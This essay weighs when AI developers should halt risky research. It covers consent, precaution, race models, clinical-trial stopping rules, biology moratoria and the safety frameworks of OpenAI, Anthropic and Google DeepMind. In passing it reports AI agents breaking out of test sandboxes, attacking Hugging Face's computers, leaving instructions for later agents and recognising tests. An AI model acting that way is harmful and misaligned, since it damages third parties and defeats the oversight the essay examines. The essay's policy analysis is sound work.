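Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test, and nobody asked for its consent. Neither fact matters in a calculation of expected value, because a large enough gain to one party can outweigh any loss to another. Many people think both matter a great deal, and that researchers should stop when they expose others to a serious risk without consent. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate.

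A rule against exposing people to any risk without their consent would forbid ordinary activities such as driving, which puts pedestrians at some risk. The rule therefore has to be limited to serious risks, and people will disagree about which risks are serious. When a risk falls on everyone, unanimous consent is impossible, and the nearest substitute is a decision by elected governments. That requires voters to know what the risks are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes informed public debate harder.

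People do not consent to a halt either. Someone with a fatal illness might prefer to take the chance, and Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Defenders of the consent rule answer that withholding a possible cure is different from putting someone in danger. Philosophers have long argued about that distinction, and whether the consent argument persuades someone will depend largely on their view of it.

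The rule works best on a small scale. An evaluator can confine a test to computers whose owners have agreed to it, and stop the test if an agent accesses any other computer. This condition would have been usable in all of the July incidents. For a whole research programme, the rule is more a claim about who should decide when to stop than a criterion for stopping.

### Precaution and the cost of delay

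The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. The weak form holds that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protective measures. Few people object to this, but it doesn't specify which measures to take, and a better sandbox might satisfy it. The strong form puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must stop the activity until they can show that it is safe. Such proof requires many test runs without a failure, and even these are weak evidence about a model that recognises tests, so the strong form could halt frontier training for a very long time.

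*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes close to the strong form. It argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so governments should set conservative limits and stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. It also argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement.

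The usual objection is that delay would also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. On the assumption most favourable to the objection, AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, so a month's delay would lead to about 5 million deaths. Even then, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everybody by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

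*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how much a month of delay would lower the risk. It multiplies the safety knowledge that a month adds by the danger still ahead, then subtracts the danger of spending another month with existing models. In the paper's illustrative scenario, which starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, the first month of delay lowers that chance by about 3 percentage points, roughly 45 times the break-even figure. If the chance were only 1% and a month of safety work cut it by a fiftieth, the reduction would be 0.02 points and the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. People who disagree about pausing may therefore agree on the ethics but disagree about the size of the risk and how fast safety research reduces it.

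Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push the work towards less scrupulous developers, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances in a dangerous jump when the pause ends. He gives no probabilities, and some of these outcomes would have opposite effects, so the list is best used to identify faults to avoid when designing a pause.

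### Slowing down instead of stopping

Some people would never stop research, and would slow it down or add safeguards instead. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives this position a formal basis by modelling a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and that may care less about harm than the public does. The regulator does not know how much the firm has learned. The rule with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This finding depends on the regulator being able to enforce the cap. The cap can be zero, which stops the firm from scaling up, for as long as the evidence is bad.

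In other models too, slowing down can come close to stopping. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast AI would go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In its illustrative scenario, three competing labs put 50% of their computing power into making models more capible and finish in 18 months. If they instead followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06% and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

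Adding safeguards without limiting speed helps less in this scenario. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would offset part of the benefit by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. All of these figures depend on the assumptions, above all that safety research makes steady progress. Gan finds that without such progress, slower development only prolongs the danger.

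When an AI agent is breaking into someone's computer, the person watching that run has to stop it, whatever the right speed is for the field as a whole. Slowing down research would not stop the break-in.

### When rivals keep going

A developer that halts may simply give the lead to a competitor that doesn't. How serious this is depends on what each lab would do if it could be sure the other would halt. The numbers in the two tables below are invented, and only their order matters. The first number in each cell is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's.

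In this table, each lab prefers to pause if the other does:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If lab B pauses, lab A gets 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing, so it pauses. If B continues, A does better by continuing too. Distrust alone can therefore lead the labs to race, even though neither wants to. With these payoffs, A should pause if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will. Verification, such as inspectors who can see what each lab is training, is enough to give A that confidence.

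The next table differs only in the payoff for continuing alone, which is now 5:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each lab gains by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Verification doesn't help, because each lab would continue even if it were certain that the other had stopped, so the labs need enforcement. A penalty of between 1 and 2 for continuing would make the situation like the first table, and a larger one would make pausing the better choice whatever the other lab did.

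Researchers disagree about which table describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the second table to people who favour racing. It rejects that table, arguing that these people overestimate the gains from winning and overlook how racing provokes opponents to race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, so the players race however large the catastrophe would be. If the model is right, the argument from irreversibility has little force for a lab in a close race, even though it still applies to the world as a whole.

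Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that whether firms race or hold back depends on how dangerous the technology is. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome among simple strategies that depend on the current state of the race. When the danger is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the first table, and when it is high, only restraint is stable. But the firms consider only their own lost profits, so a danger that the public would find intolerable might still be low enough for them to race.

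Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that hides its internal models can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Poor monitoring is also a problem in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where firms facing high danger want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot see clearly whether their rivals have stopped, each continues in the hope that the other will stop first.

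In Gan's model, one lab achieves little by setting an example of restraint, because each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. With three labs, the group would accept a month's delay if it lowered cumulative danger by at least 0.25%, while a competing lab would require a reduction of 8.3%. A voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan set the strength of competition to reproduce an assumed pace of racing, so the 8.3% illustrates the mechanism and is not a measurement of real labs.

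### How racing erodes safety

Labs in a race can also neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

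Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, so with n equal teams the expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals this loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

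Information about rivals' capabilities increases the danger. When the two teams with full enmity can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a close rival has more reason to cut corners. The other patterns have exceptions. For instance, adding teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

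This seems to contradict the finding of Fudenberg and Koh that secrecy makes restraint harder. The difference is that Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety only once, so a team can use information to compete but not to respond when a rival breaks an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh assume that teams can respond, which is more realistic for labs that watch each other for years. The older model is still a useful warning that publishing who is ahead, without any agreement to slow down, could speed up the race. It does not cover halting, because no team has the option to stop.

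*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from human participants, who chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The finding suggests that the trailing lab needs as much watching as the leader, though players in an idealised game may not behave as AI companies do.

### Fixed lines and case-by-case judgement

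The main advantage of a fixed line is that it is harder to argue with under pressure than a judgement made at the time. OpenAI's staff had a test to finish and a plausible reason to let it run. A rule to suspend any run whose agents reached the internet without permission would have applied in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Rivals and regulators can also check more easily whether a lab has kept to a fixed line than whether it has judged well, which matters if labs will pause only when others do.

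How well a stopping threshold works depends on what it measures. A developer that has to stop when a model scores 50% on some test has a reason to prefer a test on which its models score 45%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that limiting only computing power or only algorithms would let AI abilities keep growing through improvements in the other.

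A line can also be too sensitive. In the invented example, a well-behaved model breaks out in 2% of tests, so over 100 independent tests it has an 87% chance of breaking out at least once. A rule that halted the whole programme after any breakout would stop nearly every developer, good or bad. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they check a trial's results repeatedly, so they set statistical boundaries in advance.

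Judgement lets decision-makers use evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Bostrom models a decision-maker who tests a system repeatedly, launching soon if the tests go well and waiting if they go badly. He finds that this does better than a fixed delay, and adds that it works only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. AISI's delay in reconsidering internet access shows that they may not be.

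The adaptive speed limit is one compromise, since the regulator fixes how the cap responds to evidence rather than the cap itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, under their assumptions, it is the only such worst-case rule that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. A simpler compromise is for a developer to suspend a run when it crosses a fixed line and use judgement to decide when to resume it. Suspending one run for a day does little harm and may have to happen before anyone understands the incident. Restarting can wait for an investigation, and the developer can ask whoever wants to restart to make the case for it.

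## How other sciences have stopped dangerous research

Medical researchers combine fixed rules with judgement when they decide whether to stop a clinical trial. Before the trial begins, they write down when the results will be reviewed and how strong the evidence must be to justify stopping early. An independent committee then reviews the results and advises them. Biologists have also halted, or tried to prevent, whole kinds of experiment, usually with much vaguer rules for starting again.

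### Clinical trials and their monitoring boards

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison group. If the treatment is killing people, the trial should stop, and if it is clearly saving them, the comparison group should get it too. Someone has to check the results before the trial ends. The people running the trial are badly placed to do this, because most of them hope it will succeed, and knowing which group was doing better could affect whom they recruit and how they treat patients. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that an independent data monitoring committee check the results.

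The committee that monitors a clinical trial's results usually only advises on whether to stop it. In a British trial for patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, the monitoring committee reviews confidential results about once a year and makes a recommendation to a steering committee, which advises the trial's managers. According to the trial's protocol, *Frailty-adjusted therapy in Transplant Non-Eligible patients with newly diagnosed Multiple Myeloma*, only the monitoring committee and two statisticians see the unblinded results of the second formal analysis. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing protocols, researchers should state in advance how independent the monitoring committee is of the trial's sponsor and funder, and who makes the final decision to stop the trial.

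Checking a trial's results early, and stopping if they look significant, makes false positives more likely. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 trials of a useless treatment, about 50 would pass this test by luck if each team checked once, at the end. If each team checked five times at equal intervals and stopped as soon as its result passed, about 142 would pass. The extra 92 are trials that passed an earlier check but would have failed the final one had they continued.

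Five looks at the data give a false alarm 14% of the time, compared with 23% for five unrelated tests, because each look includes the patients from the earlier ones and so the results tend to agree. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* gave false-alarm rates above 8% for two looks and above 11% for four. *CONSORT 2025* gives a rate closer to 19% for five interim analyses, but the standard calculation gives that rate for ten equally spaced looks.

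The remedy is to demand much stronger evidence early on, when results rest on few patients and are unstable. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed the best-known way of doing this in 1979. Let z be the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. A single test at the 5% level requires z to be at least 1.96 in either direction. With K planned looks, O'Brien and Fleming set the boundary at look k to c × √(K/k), and choose c so that the whole series gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For five looks, c is about 2.04:

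| Look | Share of the data | z needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

At the first look, the average difference between the groups has to be five times as large as at the last. A difference that big almost never occurs by chance, so the early looks use up very little of the 5% and the final test is only slightly stricter than usual. In the A/B testing simulations, adding one interim look raised the maximum sample size only slightly, from 500 to at most 519.

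*A randomized control trial to compare mortality* describes a trial in Uganda that used boundaries of this type to compare two kinds of blood transfusion for cancer patients. The trial's board consisted of a haematologist, a methodologist and a biostatistician, none of them affiliated with the study. The boundary for declaring a difference was 2.96 with half the data in and 2.36 with three-quarters in. The lower boundaries, for stopping the trial if it was unlikely to show a difference, were 0.33 and 1.29. Crossing a boundary need not end a trial, and a sample protocol in *SPIRIT 2025* lets researchers continue even after the treatment has passed the test for efficacy.

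AI developers should not simply copy these boundaries. They are strictest at the start because stopping a trial too soon for an apparent benefit can lead doctors to use a useless drug. When testing whether an AI system is dangerous, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, so stopping early should require less evidence than stopping later.

Developers could still copy the practice of working out the false-alarm rate before the first test. For the well-behaved model that breaks out in 2% of tests, halting the programme at the fifth breakout instead of the first would cut the chance of a false alarm over 100 tests from 87% to about 5%. A model that breaks out half the time would still trigger a halt after about ten tests. But this rule is acceptable only if the first four breakouts can't hurt anybody.

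### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In January 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted gene therapy trials at a University of Pennsylvania institute after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in another of the institute's trials. Gelsinger had a mild form of a genetic disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and diet and drugs kept it under control. The phase 1 trial was designed mainly to find the right dose, and *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that he did not stand to benefit much from it. On 13 September 1999 the researchers injected him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

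According to *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing*, the investigators did not tell Gelsinger about dangerous side effects in earlier patients, or about monkeys that had died after receiving the treatment. They also failed to assess his condition adequately and underestimated the potency of a virus stock they had stored for 25 months.

The case against the university and the company was mostly about money. According to *Legal liabilities in research*, the family's lawsuit alleged that the university was to receive a stake in Genovo, the trial's sponsor, in place of research funding. It also alleged that physicians in the programme had substantial financial interests in the technology, and that nobody told Gelsinger the extent of these interests before he agreed to take part. If the allegations were true, the people who set up this arrangement share responsibility with those who gave the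 injection, because they let people with a stake in the treatment decide whether it was safe to continue.

The parties settled, so no court divided the fault between them or decided whether someone in authority who knows, or ought to know, of such a conflict of interest has a legal duty to stop the research. In 2005 the university paid the US government about $517,000 to settle separate claims about how researchers had reported on the trial. The lead investigator, James Wilson, accepted restrictions on his clinical research until 2010. Neither the university nor Wilson admitted wrongdoing.

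A later halt in gene therapy was wider and better defined. In August 2002, a child in a French trial developed a leukaemia-like illness after the therapy had successfully treated the child's severe immune deficiency. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that in January 2003, after learning of a second case, the FDA halted all gene therapy trials that used the same class of virus in blood stem cells. Two similar cases in one small trial were much harder to attribute to chance than one. An advisory committee met at the end of February to discuss safeguards for trials in life-threatening diseases, and the FDA eased the halt in April.

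### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1974 biologists called their first halt to a whole kind of experiment, though no accident had prompted it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg's group at Stanford had joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Other scientists worried that bacteria carrying such combinations might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two types of experiment, a request they had no power to enforce. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other joined animal virus genes to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

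The moratorium was to last until scientists met to discuss the risks, which they did at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. There they replaced most of the moratorium with graded rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the scientists adopted the principles that researchers should consider containment when they design an experiment and that it should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach.

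The halt gave scientists seven months to prepare rules that let most of the work resume. It is much harder to say whether it prevented any harm. No epidemic followed, but that could be because the precautions worked or because the danger had always been small. NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, as evidence grew that the danger was small. It is now consulting on a replacement. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biohazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk research.

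### The pauses on gain-of-function research

By late 2011, two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass between humans. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how the lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on such work in January 2012, which lasted a year. Three leading flu researchers called for it to end, arguing that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The scientists who had paused their own work also judged when it was safe to restart.

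In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for research "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause followed recent accidents at several government laboratories, including shipments of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. None of the accidents involved enhancing a pandemic virus, but they showed that even the best laboratories made mistakes. Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

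Funding was to resume once the government adopted a new policy. The Department of Health and Human Services did not adopt one until December 2017, and the pause stayed in force for agencies that never wrote one. The new rules required a review above the level of the funding agency, but only four proposals went through it in seven years. In one survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might fall under the rules. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

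Defining dangerous research was difficult from the start. Some researchers objected that nobody can predict what an experiment will produce, since otherwise there would be no need to do it. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have begun. NIH used a more concrete rule in a grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan. If an engineered virus grew in culture to more than ten times the concentration of its parent strain, the researchers had to stop and report it. A laboratory can check that easily, though growth in culture is only a rough guide to danger in people.

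American policy has since become much stricter. In 2025 the president ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, one notice gave grant holders 13 days to report affected work. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

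The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now bans federal funding for the most dangerous work. If a project may unexpectedly meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. If such a result is not recognised and reported, both the researcher and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. The institution needs a review committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest, and a separate national body reviews proposals that might fall under the ban.

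Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, said in the Chinese article that the policy could be either too loose or too strict.

### The call not to create mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody should create one. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to respond to a mirror infection in people, animals or plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium.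 The paper could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species.

Adamala and colleagues also doubt that containment would be enough. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but once it existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. The benefits look small by comparison, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without the bacterium. The group therefore wants funders not to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and wants nobody to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Research on individual mirror molecules and most work on synthetic cells could continue.

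Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some of the scientists had received a $3 million American grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells, so they were giving up a goal of their own. The scientists say that compelling evidence of safety would change their minds, but it is unclear who could produce it. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that people would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed. If researchers can learn whether something is safe only by taking the dangerous step, a halt "until we know more" may in practice be permanent.

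Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. The American policy issued on 20 July 2026 ruled out funding for the creation of mirror organisms, although *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said on 31 July that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Private laboratories remain free to try to create these organisms, and an article in Think Global Health argues that restraint by scientists needs to become lasting policy.

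### How well the comparison with AI holds

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, so a halt on frontier training would involve few parties, much like the first halt on recombinant DNA research. That advantage of having few parties disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights. The companies also work in rival countries, and a letter from scientists may not bind them. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. A worldwide halt in AI would probably need something closer to the treaty.

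A bigger difference is that AI developers already make their money from the models they would have to stop improving. When Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene cloning, signed Berg's letter, nobody was selling products made with the technique. Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Drug companies also have a lot of money at stake and still stop trials, but they cannot sell a drug in the United States until the FDA has examined the evidence and approved it. American law requires no such approval for a new AI model.

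Biologists also depend heavily on public money, so the White House could pause their work without a new law. According to the 2026 policy, stopping privately funded research would take further legislation. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so a funding pause would have little effect on it.

Danger is harder to measure in AI than in a drug trial. A trial compares deaths in two groups that differ only in their treatment. An evaluator can count breakouts, but seldom has a comparison model known to be safe, and one run can influence the next, as when an agent in AISI's test left instructions that later agents followed. But evaluators can at least study an existing AI model. Mirror bacteria do not exist yet, so scientists have to estimate their danger from theory and from experiments on their parts. The growth limit in the Wuhan grant is the closest biological equivalent of a capability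 threshold, and in both cases the measured quantity may not track the harm.

The independent board would be the easiest safeguard for AI developers to copy. A clinical trial's committee sees results before the sponsor does, on dates set in advance. METR and Redwood's researchers saw OpenAI's records only after the attack on Hugging Face, and only for dates that OpenAI chose. A developer could instead send the results of every safety test during training to an outside committee whose members hold no shares in the company and can recommend a halt. Without a regulator behind the committee, the developer could still ignore its advice, but it would know that outsiders had seen the evidence.

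### The halts that people remember

These cases probably make stopping look easier than it is. People retell the story of Asilomar because scientists complied, while a proposed moratorium that nobody joined would leave little for historians to find. Participants also told much of the Asilomar story themselves. *A Controversy On Tape* examines oral history and mythmaking in the American genetic engineering debate that followed the meeting.

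Most of the known failures came to light as scandals. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy although a review board had rejected his protocol. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* says that he defended himself by claiming to have a unique combination of skills, and that he lost all his federal research funding, but only after he had treated the patients.

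Some successful halts are also invisible because review boards turn down dangerous experiments without the public hearing of them, so nobody can work out from the famous cases how often halts succeed. Mirror bacteria offer a fairer test, since scientists called for a ban on creating them before anyone knew whether others would respect it. But the presentation *Mirror life* (2025) estimates that creating such bacteria could become possible in 10 to 30 years, and until then nobody can break the ban.

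## The stopping conditions AI developers have written for themselves

Several AI developers have written rules for themselves, usually called safety frameworks, that resemble the growth limit in the Wuhan grant. A framework specifies a danger, a test for it, a capability threshold, the safeguards required at that threshold, and what the company will do if it lacks those safeguards. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company can change its own.

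### How OpenAI gets from a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant only for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face caused far less harm than that.

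OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is at High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also at Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a goal. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release and keep the model secure while developing it. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards against severe harm during development. Until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

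OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand what score on each one would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find the most it can do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because better tools may later let the same model do more.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, perhaps by outside experts. It also considers other evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its decision.

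If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on how it could still cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends what to do, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and can do so without waiting for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

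A clinical trial's monitoring committee also only advises, but its members are meant to be independent of the sponsor. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides on releases and also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, for one-year terms.

Critics also objected to the content of the 2025 version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, says it is "very unclear" how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse work, and that the Critical threshold for cyber sounds extremely high. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to the removal of persuasion from the list of dangers. OpenAI replies that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and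 EU law, does include risk tiers for "harmful manipulation", so OpenAI seems to have found it easier to drop the subject from a document it controlled.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The policy committed Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to keep them safe. Before the 2026 rewrite, if a model passed a threshold, Anthropic could deploy or even store it only with the required safeguards in place, though the policy also provided for cases where they weren't ready.

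Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Anthropic (2026), the new policy relies instead on "roadmaps" of safety goals and on published reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models.

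Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and the world is no safer. The careful developer is in the position of the lab in the earlier tables that pauses while its rival continues and gets a payoff of zero. Critics reply that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, the policy could have said so in 2023. Earlier versions of the policy did let Anthropic relax its safeguards in extreme cases involving a reckless rival, but only as an exception to a general promise.

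Anthropic was also finding it harder to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work, though its policy did not require one.

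After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This is not much of a commitment, since a company with no policy has the same freedom.

Later that month Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can now ask for an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. This makes the trust more like the independent board of a clinical trial, but its new powers do not include ordering a halt.

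In 2024 Anthropic disclosed some small breaches of its earlier policy, including a round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the testing interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be right, but the change also shows that a company can relax deadlines it sets for itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with 14 other companies, including Google, Meta and xAI. Each company agreed to set its own limits beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those limits. Nobody has the power to enforce the limits.

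Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) said it stood by these commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with them. If a model's risks were above the limit and a rival was close behind, Anthropic could continue under its own policy but not under the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competition. The conflict is theoretical as long as Anthropic judges its models' risks to be below the limit.

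### How the frameworks compare

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is mainly about safeguards. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", Google protects the model's weights against theft and reviews the argument for its safety before a public launch.

| | Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
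|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Ability to help make new chemical or biological weapons, or to double the pace of AI progress, among others | High or Critical ability in weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | Critical levels of ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research |
| What follows | Safeguards and published risk reports; a delay only in limited circumstances | High: safeguards. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security measures and a safety review |
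| Training and internal use | Risk reports cover deployed models | High: security controls, and further safeguards for some internal use. Critical: safeguards throughout development | Security of the weights, and a review of large-scale internal use at the AI research levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Google's internal councils |
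| Who can overrule or review | The trust can ask for an outside review | The board can reverse decisions, and one of its committees can review them | Nobody outside the company |
| Exception for competitors | No duty to delay without a significant lead | Safeguards can be weaker if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |

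OpenAI's exception for competitors is narrower than Anthropic's, which requires a rival only to be close, not to have done anything wrong. To weaken its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI can still lower its standards because a rival was careless.

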